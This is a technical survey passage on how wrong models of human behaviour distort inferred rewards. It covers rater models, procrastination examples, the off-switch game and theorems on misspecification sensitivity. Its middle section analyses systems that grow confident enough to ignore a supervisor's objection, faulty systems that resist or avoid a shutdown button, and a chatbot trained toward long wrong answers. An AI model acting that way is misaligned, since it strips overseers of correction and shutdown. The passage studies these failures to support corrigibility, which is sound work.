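The usual formula for a standard error assumes that the model is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a simple case where the formula fails. If a model assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when it is really 4, its intervals are half as wide as they should be, and a "95 percent" interval contains the true mean only about 67 percent of the time. Robust standard errors, calculated with the sandwich formula, correct the width by using the observed scatter.

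The corrected interval is still centred on the best-fitting wrong value. For the first pair of answers, even the width stays the same, because Bradley-Terry predicts the win rate correctly. Both the ordinary formula and the robust (sandwich) formula give −0.20 ± 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons. David Freedman's *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) makes the general point that if the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may help with the variance, but the parameters themselves are probably meaningless except as descriptions of the data.

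A gap between the ordinary and robust standard errors can still be a useful warning. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* (King and Roberts, 2015) argues that when the two diverge, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that nothing else in the model is biased. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the model is right, as the example of the raters shows.

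### Nine days of procrastination

A surprising observation can also make the learner's confidence collapse. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified IRL, simulate a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or relaxes. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She gets nothing if she misses the deadline. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

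They compare two models of Alice. The "Optimal" model assumes that she plans perfectly apart from random slips, and estimates how noisy her choices are. The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows her to be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. For example, suppose she divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$, and that working has a utility of $-1$ but brings a reward of 20 ten days later. Working today feels worth $20/11 - 1 \approx 0.8$, but planning to work tomorrow feels worth $20/12 - 1/2 \approx 1.2$. She therefore puts the work off every day until the deadline, when the only alternative to working is missing it.

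Under the Optimal model, someone with $R$ well above 1 should work on day one, since waiting gains nothing. Every day of relaxing is therefore evidence that Alice doesn't care about the task, and after six days the learner is very confident of this. When she finishes it on day nine, the estimate of $R$ jumps back to roughly where it was before she did anything. The model can fit eight days of waiting followed by work only if her choices are mostly noise, and noisy choices are weak evidence about $R$. A learner using the Possibly Discounting model never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the models would be larger with a longer deadline.

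The noise parameter kept the learner's mistake from lasting, but the learner had to discard nine days of evidence. An assistant that had to act on day six, before the correction, might have cancelled the task. The better model avoided this because its designers had anticipated procrastination.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her real goal could predict all 100, but it does worse if it wrongly predicts that she will take two days off. Large errors about what people value may therefore reduce predictive accuracy very little, especially when their goals are far in the future.

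Maximum likelihood, which scores models by the logarithms of their probabilities, doesn't guarantee the right result either. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day. It loses a total of 1.0 over the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, when she does something else, for a total of 5.6. A goal model that gives a probability of 0.94 to what she actually does each day loses 6.2, so the data favour the enjoyment model. If a shortcut to the goal then appears, the enjoyment model predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring work.

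The available data may make this worse. Internet services mostly have short snapshots of many people, and a snapshot of a random day would show boring work 99 times out of 100. Even a long record of one person's online activity might include the evenings she spent reading course notes but omit the exam and the job she got afterwards.

One objection is that real behaviour contains more clues. A student who reads only what is on the syllabus behaves differently from one who reads for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should make better detailed predictions. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but give a counterexample from language. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. A more realistic model can therefore predict worse, though how often this happens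 with human goals is an empirical question. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what someone does when a shortcut opens.

### What the posterior leaves out

Sampling uncertainty comes from having few observations, and an ordinary posterior captures it. In the rater example, it is the margin that shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02.

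Identification uncertainty remains when several rewards explain the observations equally well, like the true and shaped rewards for the commuter at the fork. A posterior also reflects this uncertainty if the model includes those rewards, because further drives don't change the learner's initial odds between them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) similarly proves that if the person's action is best under two candidate goals, the learner's probability for the true goal stays below 1, even if the person never makes mistakes.

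A posterior that uses only one human model leaves out uncertainty about that model. The estimate −0.20 ± 0.02 is conditional on Bradley-Terry being right and doesn't account for raters who don't check.

A learner can include some of this uncertainty by treating the checking rate as unknown, which makes its estimate less precise but shows which data to collect. The 45 percent win rate is compatible with any checking rate from 45 to 100 percent. If raters always check, the reward difference is −0.20. If they check 90 percent of the time, it is zero, and if they check half the time, it is +2.20. More comparisons of the same pair can't narrow this range, but comparing the long correct answer with the long wrong one can. The long correct answer wins 70 percent of the time instead of 45. The extra 25 points come from raters who don't check and choose at random between the two long answers, so those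 raters must account for half of the comparisons.

This works only for alternatives that someone has put in the model. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* warns that Bayesian model comparison measures only relative performance, so the data can overwhelmingly favour a model that still predicts very poorly. A neuroscience study, *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, tested what happens when the true model is missing. The researchers generated a wiring diagram from one model of a brain circuit, removed that model from the candidates and ran the inference. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the wrong models instead of spreading evenly. These tended to resemble the missing model, so the result was still somewhat informative. But similar predictions are little help when inferring values, because the two models of the raters predict the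 same choices and disagree about which answer is better.

### When a system optimises the reward

Bradley-Terry predicts the raters' choices with errors of less than half a percentage point, so it would be an excellent model if the company only wanted predictions. But its scores cause problems when the company trains a chatbot to maximise them. In the best fit to the three pairs, making a long wrong answer correct adds 0.86 to its score (the true value is 2.20), while making a short correct answer long adds 1.08 (the true value is zero).

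Suppose the learned reward keeps adding 1.08 for each further step in length. A wrong answer that is one step longer than a short correct one then outscores it by 0.22, and a wrong answer that is five steps longer outscores it by 4.5. The true reward for either wrong answer is 2.20 lower than for the correct one. If writing longer answers leaves the chatbot less effort for checking facts, training will favour length, and answers will become longer than any the raters saw. The reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons will not change, so measuring it will not reveal the problem.

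More data would have reduced the random errors that caused one of 1,000 equally good routes to be overrated, but it does not reduce the overvaluation of length. More data also weakens pessimism, because the lowest reward consistent with the data moves closer to the estimate. Pessimism would still penalise lengths that raters never saw if the learner treated the effect of length as unknown at those lengths, but a learner that assumes the effect is constant would extrapolate with confidence.

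### Deferring only while uncertain

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about the reward will make AI systems accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person switch it off. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to let her decide, because she will stop it only if the action is bad for her. This result belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework, in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is.

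Suppose a system can send users the long answer, which gains 10 if it is better and loses 10 if it isn't. Let $p$ be the system's probability that the long answer is better. Sending it immediately is worth $20p-10$ on average. Showing it first to a supervisor who never makes mistakes is worth $10p$, which is at least as good for every $p$. If the supervisor is right only 90 percent of the time, asking is worth $10p-1$, and the system does better by not asking once $p$ exceeds 0.9. With the Bradley-Terry model above, $p$ is 0.84 after 100 comparisons, so the system asks. After 1,000 comparisons, $p$ is over 0.999, so the system sends the wrong answer without asking and would treat an objection as one of the supervisor's mistakes.

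*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that acts on the preferences it infers, even if that means ignoring an order, can do better than one that follows every order literally. But Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such guarantees assume the robot's posterior is correct.

Carey constructs a game in which a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, so the system prefers it whatever it learns about $\theta$. The error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5 percent of cases, and each of these loses 50. These losses lower the average payoff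 by 2.5, which is more than the game's highest possible payoff of 2. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates a higher payoff from ignoring it.

If the designers instead force the system to obey the button, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives an average gain of 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit.

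Milli and colleagues proposed a check for wrong models. The robot obeys for a trial period, then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted the person's orders accurately. Carey replies that a robot whose software confuses two actions would seem to predict the orders perfectly and then carry out the wrong action. Bradley-Terry would pass a similar check on the first pair of answers, since it predicts the raters' win rate exactly. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

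The post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* and its discussion partly defend the framework. One contributor says that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that, as far as they know, CIRL's creators never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The same contributor accepts that overconfidence is dangerous, since a system convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may treat your request for chocolate as a bias. Suggested remedies include maintaining several models of the human. The post also argues against demanding complete deference, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be almost useless.

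That is a good argument for letting systems act without asking on small matters, but it doesn't justify letting a system's confidence determine whether people can switch it off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference and access to the off switch separate objectives, with strict priority over the task reward. Greater confidence about the task would then give the system no reason to resist shutdown. It could still prefer long wrong answers, but people would be able to stop it.

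## How wrong a human model can be before the reward is wrong

When raters checked the facts half the time, a correct answer won only 45 percent of comparisons against a wrong one, so a Bradley-Terry learner ranked the wrong answer higher. If the raters had checked 80 percent of the time, the correct answer would have won 72 percent, and the learner would have ranked the two correctly. Every human model is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether a small error in the model always leads to only a small error in the reward.

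*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) concluded that, under reasonable conditions, better human models give better rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that common models cannot guarantee the right decisions if they contain any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Both conclusions are correct, and they differ because the two papers measure errors differently and let the learner choose from different sets of rewards.

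### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by its parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal. If the true parameters are $\theta^*$ and the learner infers $\tilde\theta$, the reward error is the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$.

They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ and the model's predictions $\tilde\pi$. The weighted version averages over the states the person visits, given her true reward:

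$$D = E_{s}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

The worst-case version uses the largest divergence across all states and possible rewards. For the raters who check half the time, the true reward difference is 2.20, so Bradley-Terry predicts that the correct answer wins 90 percent of comparisons. It actually wins 45 percent, a divergence of 0.63.

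### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any finite set of observed actions. For each combination, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, even in the worst case, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for that person.

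For example, suppose a learner assumes that people set a thermostat to their ideal temperature plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. One woman's ideal is 18 degrees, and she follows the model almost exactly, except in a band around 24 degrees, less than a thousandth of a degree wide, where she is 1,000 times as likely to choose a setting as the model predicts. She chooses a setting in this band about once in 1,000 choices, so the divergence is only about 0.006. But her probability density is higher there than anywhere else. If the observed settings all happen to fall in that band, every observation is her most likely action, and the learner infers an ideal of 24 degrees.

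The proof works the same way and puts a narrow spike of probability around each observed action. The person's action distribution has these spikes only if her reward is the true one, so a learner that knew about them would infer that reward correctly. Since the construction works for any true reward, the error can be as large as the range of possible rewards allows.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to match the data exactly. The data are also unrepresentative. A large sample of the same woman's settings would average about 18.006 degrees, and the learner would be almost exactly right.

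### When better models give better rewards

Their second theorem bounds the average error over datasets drawn from the person's real behaviour:

$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$.

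With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing average logarithmic scores. At the true reward, the model's score is exactly $D$ below the best possible score. No reward can exceed the best possible score, so moving from the true reward to the learned reward, where the score peaks, raises it by at most $D$. If the score drops by at least $cx^2/2$ at a distance $x$ from its peak, then the distance $x$ between the true and learned rewards must satisfy $cx^2/2 \le D$. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument requires it only for the model, where a researcher can check it.

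In the rater example, for one pair of answers under Bradley-Terry, $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the win rates $p$ that the learner can predict. If the learner allows reward differences of up to 2.2 in either direction, $p$ ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9, so $c$ is about $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

| How often raters check | Correct answer wins | Inferred difference (true value 2.20) | Divergence | Squared error | Bound on squared error |
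|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 1.45 | 0.037 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.94 | 0.128 | 1.57 | 2.84 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 0.626 | 5.75 | 13.9 |

The error shrinks steadily as the model gets closer to the truth. But the bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence by three quarters. The bound also depends on how extreme the learner allows preferences to be. If the learner allows differences of up to 6, $c$ falls to about 0.0025 and the bound becomes 36 times looser.

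Log-concavity can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a person at the centre of a three-by-three grid who gets the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$ for going up. Going up is her best move only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. If a learner sees her go up, the likelihood has one peak at low values of $\theta$ and another at high values. A small error in the model could move the best estimate from one peak to the other.

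### False beliefs and short-sightedness

People overestimate their control over chance events and underestimate inertia. Let $\Delta$ measure such false beliefs: for each action, add up the gaps between the outcome probabilities the person believes in and those the learner assumes, then take the largest total. Hong and colleagues show that

$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. If the person is instead short-sighted, discounting by $\gamma^*$ when the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, then

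$$D \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

Both bounds shrink to zero as the error in the human model does, but their constants are very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a belief error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750. If the person discounts by 0.97 instead of 0.98, the bound is 500. A divergence of 0.63 was enough to reverse the ranking of the two answers, so the bounds give little practical reassurance, and the experiments give more.

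In the simplest experiments, simulated people crossed three 8-by-4 grids towards a goal worth 3, avoiding lava and with the option of stopping at a waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, choosing from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and were too willing to make the dangerous trip to the goal. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence also predicted reward error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same belief changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

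Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of simulated pilots, who either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

They then recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the imitated behaviour. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as they did, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate.

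This is good evidence for similar tasks, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and its range was known. The human experiment also improved the model by blending it with the behaviour it was meant to explain. A researcher who instead adds a theory of one bias may make the inferred reward worse by removing an error that had been offsetting another.

### Errors that leave decisions unchanged

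Skalse and Abate ask whether the learned reward would lead to the same decisions as the true one. They assume unlimited data, so the learner can determine the person's decision rule exactly. The learner then selects a reward that would produce that rule if its human model were correct.

Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best decision rules or, more strictly, if they rank all decision rules in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a system cannot find the best rule, because it ensures that any improvement under the learned reward is also an improvement under the true reward.

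Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by reward shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if the highway is jammed half the time, a reward of 2 when it is clear and 0 when it is jammed is equivalent to a reward of 1 either way.

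They then compare three human models. In the optimality model, the person takes only her best actions. In the Boltzmann model, each choice is noisy, but she values each action as if she will choose perfectly afterwards. In the maximum causal entropy model, she gets a bonus for varying her behaviour and takes it into account when she plans. The commuter at the fork followed this last model.

The two noisy models can differ on which action is most likely. Suppose one road leads to a single café worth 2 and another leads to a choice of five cafés worth 1 each. A Boltzmann chooser takes the first road more often. With a bonus weight of 1, a maximum causal entropy chooser values the second road at $1+\log 5 \approx 2.6$ and takes it more often.

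| Human model | Errors that preserve the best decision rules | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, since even correct data do not determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The Boltzmann model tolerates quite a lot of error by the weaker standard. Raters who check 80 percent of the time meet its condition for this pair, but raters who check half the time do not. By the stricter standard it tolerates only a wrong $\beta$, which multiplies the whole reward by a constant, and only if the person's true $\beta$ is the same in every state. If a commuter chooses carefully in the morning and carelessly at night, the learner can still identify her best choices, but it will exaggerate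 how much the morning choices matter compared with the night ones.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

All three models need exactly the right discount factor to guarantee the right decisions. This is hard to achieve because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

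Even a small error in the human model matters, as a simple example shows. Two commuters, each with a discount factor of 0.9, can drive straight home, which is worth 1, or stop at a shop. The first gets nothing from the stop. The second gains 900 from going to the shop and loses 1,000 when she leaves it, one step later. After discounting, the loss counts as 900, so the stop is worth nothing to her either, and the two behave identically.

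A learner that assumes 0.89 must therefore infer the same reward for both. But at 0.89 the second commuter's stop is worth $900-890=10$. A planner using that discount factor should send her to the shop and the first commuter straight home, so the learner's reward will be wrong for at least one of them. Assuming 0.8999 would not fix this, because larger rewards that cancel out could still mislead the learner.

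Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar failure. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a walker on an icy grid who tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives 2 for a diagonal move to the right and −1 for a straight one, which also averages 1 on the ice. Both rewards have the opposite sign for moves to the left. The walker behaves identically under either reward on the ice, but on dry ground, where every step goes as intended, the first reward favours stepping right and the second favours stepping left.

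### A distance between rewards

In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct decisions. To test this, they needed to measure how far apart two rewards are. Euclidean distance is a poor measure because doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any decisions. It also puts a tiny reward close to its negative, even though the two lead to opposite decisions.

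They use STARC, a measure they had developed with colleagues. For each reward, it finds the smallest reward that differs from the original only by shaping and redistribution, and scales it to length one. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their standardised versions. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all decision rules identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse.

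For a single choice between routes, finding the smallest version means subtracting the average reward. The river-loving commuter's rewards for the highway, river road and city streets were −2.0, −1.5 and −3.0, which become 0.17, 0.67 and −0.83. If only time counts, the rewards are −2.0, −2.5 and −3.0, which become 0.5, 0 and −0.5. After scaling, the STARC distance between the two sets is 0.42. Doubling the river lover's original rewards moves them a Euclidean distance of 3.9 but a STARC distance of zero.

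When raters who check half the time compare the three answers, the best-fitting wrong reward is 0.58 from the true one. Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, which is half the distance between perpendicular unit vectors, although Skalse and Abate give this figure as 0.5.

A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one instead of the other loses little, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst decision rules. A large distance means that some pair of decision rules would produce a large loss by the same measure. Under EPIC, an older and widely used distance, two rewards that differ only by redistribution can be almost the maximum distance apart.

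By this measure, Skalse and Abate's expectation was wrong. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, prevents the learner from guaranteeing a distance below 0.5. They also find that if people's behaviour differs slightly from the model in an arbitrary way, no human model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward can guarantee a distance below 1.

The result about arbitrary differences is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on people who barely care which option they get. Someone who values the river road 0.01 more than the highway takes it 50.25 percent of the time, and someone who values it 0.01 less takes it 49.75 percent of the time. Their rewards are opposites, so the STARC distance between them is 1, and a slight error in the model could make the learner confuse them. STARC measures loss relative to the most a person could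 lose, so this confusion counts as a complete failure even though neither person would lose much. Requiring a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects decisions would exclude this case. A minimum size for the whole reward would not, because nearly all of it could be a constant that affects no decision.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for the Boltzmann model to learn a reward within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. The person must choose as a Boltzmann chooser would if her reward were altered by at most about $2\epsilon$ times its size, ignoring the parts of the reward that do not affect how it ranks policies. A distance of 0.05 therefore allows an alteration of about 10 percent. The condition is hard to apply, because a researcher who notices a bias in someone's choices still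 has to work out what alteration of that person's reward would have the same effect.

### Why the two theories seem to disagree

The contradiction seems sharpest for the discount factor. As the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, Hong and colleagues' bound shrinks to zero, but Skalse and Abate's guarantee does not improve.

The difference comes from the rewards that each learner can infer. Suppose a learner is given that driving straight home is worth 1 and that the only other reward is a treat from the shop, worth an unknown $\theta$, which the commuter enjoys one step after deciding to stop. If she discounts by 0.9, her choices reveal $0.9\,\theta$, so a learner that assumes 0.89 overestimates $\theta$ by about 1 percent. It cannot make the larger mistake because its possible rewards do not include 900 followed by a loss of 1,000. Delay still amplifies the error. If the treat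 came 50 steps after the decision, the same learner would overestimate $\theta$ by 75 percent.

Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help, but knowing that people rarely have extreme rewards is not enough. For every true reward, however ordinary, some very different reward fits the same behaviour and fails under another discount factor. The learner must therefore also exclude such rewards from its possible answers. In the shop example, limiting every reward to between −10 and 10 reduces the distortion to at most 0.1, too little to outweigh the reward of 1 for driving straight home.

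Other restrictions help less than they seem to. If rewards cannot depend on where an action happens to lead, the icy-grid example is ruled out. But the rewards in the pool and café example already met this condition, and the shaped reward still failed once the road changed. If only one transition in the environment has a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, but only because the discount factor no longer affects which decisions are best.

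Both theories also assume that the true reward is among the rewards the learner considers. If it is not, the inferred reward will be wrong even if the model of how people choose is perfect.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data determine a single reward, which is rarely true in practice, and for leaving the log-concavity assumption largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad reward.

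Their result supports improving human models when a reward has a few unknown parameters, such as the position of a landing pad, and the data determine them. It does not guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. They measured error in the parameters partly because even a small error would cause a large loss in some environments.

Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a general guarantee for the standard models if the learner considers every possible reward. They do not show how often serious failures happen, and three small grids and one game are too few to establish that. The theorems also do not show how much a more realistic human model would help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) begins to address this question by working out which rewards fit the same behaviour when people discount hyperbolically,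 as the procrastinating Alice did.

An engineer can still test a particular system for both problems. Plotting the likelihood over the reward parameters would reveal any second peak like the one in the three-by-three grid. Refitting the reward with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities would show whether the recommended decisions change. If they do, the learner needs data from a second environment or a tighter restriction on rewards.

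## Failures when learning from demonstrations and corrections

Some wrong assumptions about people only scale the inferred reward up or down, so the learner still ranks outcomes correctly. Others change the ranking, sometimes to the exact opposite of what people want. Researchers have studied these failures by breaking one assumption at a time and comparing the inferred reward with the true one. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2021. They used simulated people in small artificial worlds, or groups of at most 60 real people, so they show how each failure happens but not how common it is.

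### Errors about noise and attention

The mildest error is a wrong $\beta$, the measure of how reliably people pick better options. It only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant:

$$\hat r = \frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}\, r.$$

If the commuter's $\beta$ is 1 and the learner assumes 5, the learner will estimate that the river road beats the highway by 0.1 instead of 0.5, but it will still send her along the river. Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that a wrong $\beta$ does not change the actions of a learner that uses maximum likelihood. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about choices with later consequences.

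A wrong $\beta$ can still do harm when the learner has other information to weigh against the choices. Milli and colleagues show that it can change the actions of a Bayesian learner, which weighs choices against prior beliefs. It also matters when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, as in *MAVRL* (2026). Some of the tests in *MAVRL* use demonstrators with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learner that assumes 10. Such a learner could treat nearly random behaviour as strong evidence and let it outweigh better data.

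The ranking can also change if people are more careful about some things than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. She does care about the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. To represent this, they give each feature of a path its own $\beta_i$:

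$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path, $\phi_i$ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, and $\theta_i$ is its true weight. The learner can infer only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ from demonstrations, so if it assumes a single $\beta$, it treats a feature the demonstrator neglects as one she doesn't care about. Suppose both features have a weight of 1, but her $\beta$ is 1 for the cup's uprightness and 0.1 for distance from the laptop. The learner infers weights of 1 and 0.1. A path that gains 0.5 on uprightness and loses 1 on distance is worse by 0.5 under the true weights, but the learner scores it as better by 0.4.

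Merker and colleagues have the robot look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to hold a feature steady when they are trying to control it. A language model helps judge which features are likely to matter. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data. But the robot can only ask about features already on its list.

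### Missing features

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose list of features was wrong. Each robot received orders from a supervisor who sometimes made mistakes, inferred a reward from them, and chose its own actions. When the list lacked some of the features the supervisor cared about, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. With extra, irrelevant features, it still did better than the obedient robot, and with enough orders it did as well as possible.

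A learner can give a spare feature a weight of zero, but it has to attribute the influence of a missing feature to something else. Suppose a view of the river is worth 1.5 to the commuter, a toll costs her 1, and every toll road she has driven follows the river, so she prefers these roads to equally fast free ones by 0.5. A learner that records tolls but not views will infer that she likes paying tolls, and may then send her down a toll road with no view. If it also recorded the number of road signs, it would eventually learn that she doesn't care about them.

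Adding the view to the model would not by itself correct the weight on tolls, because views and tolls always appear together in her drives. The learner could infer only that their weights add up to 0.5. But it could at least represent its uncertainty about each weight, and a few choices between free roads and toll roads without a view would let it estimate the two separately.

Missing features also make a robot disobey too often. It has fewer ways to make sense of an order, so it is more likely to treat a sensible order as a mistake. Extra features make it disobey less often. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period of obedience as a check. In this simulation, a trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Missing features remain a problem, and Rawat and Rust wrote in 2026 that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about".

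### Options the person never considered

A learner with the right features can still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Corrections raise the same difficulty, because the robot must guess what other corrections the person could have made.

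They tested five classes of this error in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to her, and the learner used it to infer how much she minded crossing lava and how much she minded taking a long time. They then measured regret, the reward the learner lost compared with a learner that knew her real options. Negative regret means that the error helped. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

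| Learner's list of her options | Was the best option open to her? | Average regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| Too long | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 | No clear direction |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical error did not change what the learner did. The high average in the bottom row came from a few very large regrets, the largest of which was 24.7.

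The results in the top two rows cancel exactly. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping her real list with the learner's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is therefore zero when errors in both directions are equally likely. A designer can't rely on this, because a real learner may make the same error every time.

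The errors in the bottom row can lead the learner to infer the opposite of the true reward. Suppose a commuter wants to get home quickly but knows only two routes, the city streets (30 minutes) and a farm lane (40 minutes), so she always takes the city streets. The learner has never heard of the farm lane and assumes that she also considered the highway (20 minutes) and the river road (25 minutes). Every day, it sees her take the slowest of the three routes it thinks she considered.

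Suppose the learner starts with even odds that each minute of driving is worth −0.1 or +0.1 to her. With $\beta = 1$, one drive lowers the probability that she prefers short journeys to 27 percent. After ten drives, the learner gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that she prefers long journeys. If it had known the two options she actually had, the same ten drives would have led it to give odds of 22,000 to 1 that she prefers short journeys, which is the truth.

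Adding the farm lane to the learner's list reduces the odds on the wrong answer to about 7 to 1, because she is no longer taking the slowest route on the list. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a long list. This makes the worst errors less likely but does not remove the problem. In another simulation, a person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed she had considered every path that could be best under some reward. Her demonstration crossed lava that a path ending elsewhere would have avoided. The learner became less confident than it should have been, and its regret was 0.67.

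They generated most of the option lists at random, which real people do not do. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) uses a more realistic account in which people plan with only the objects they notice. In one simulation, a driver who tends to ignore ice takes a route across it and risks sliding into parked cars. A learner that assumes she saw the ice has to attribute her route to something else, such as a preference for icy roads.

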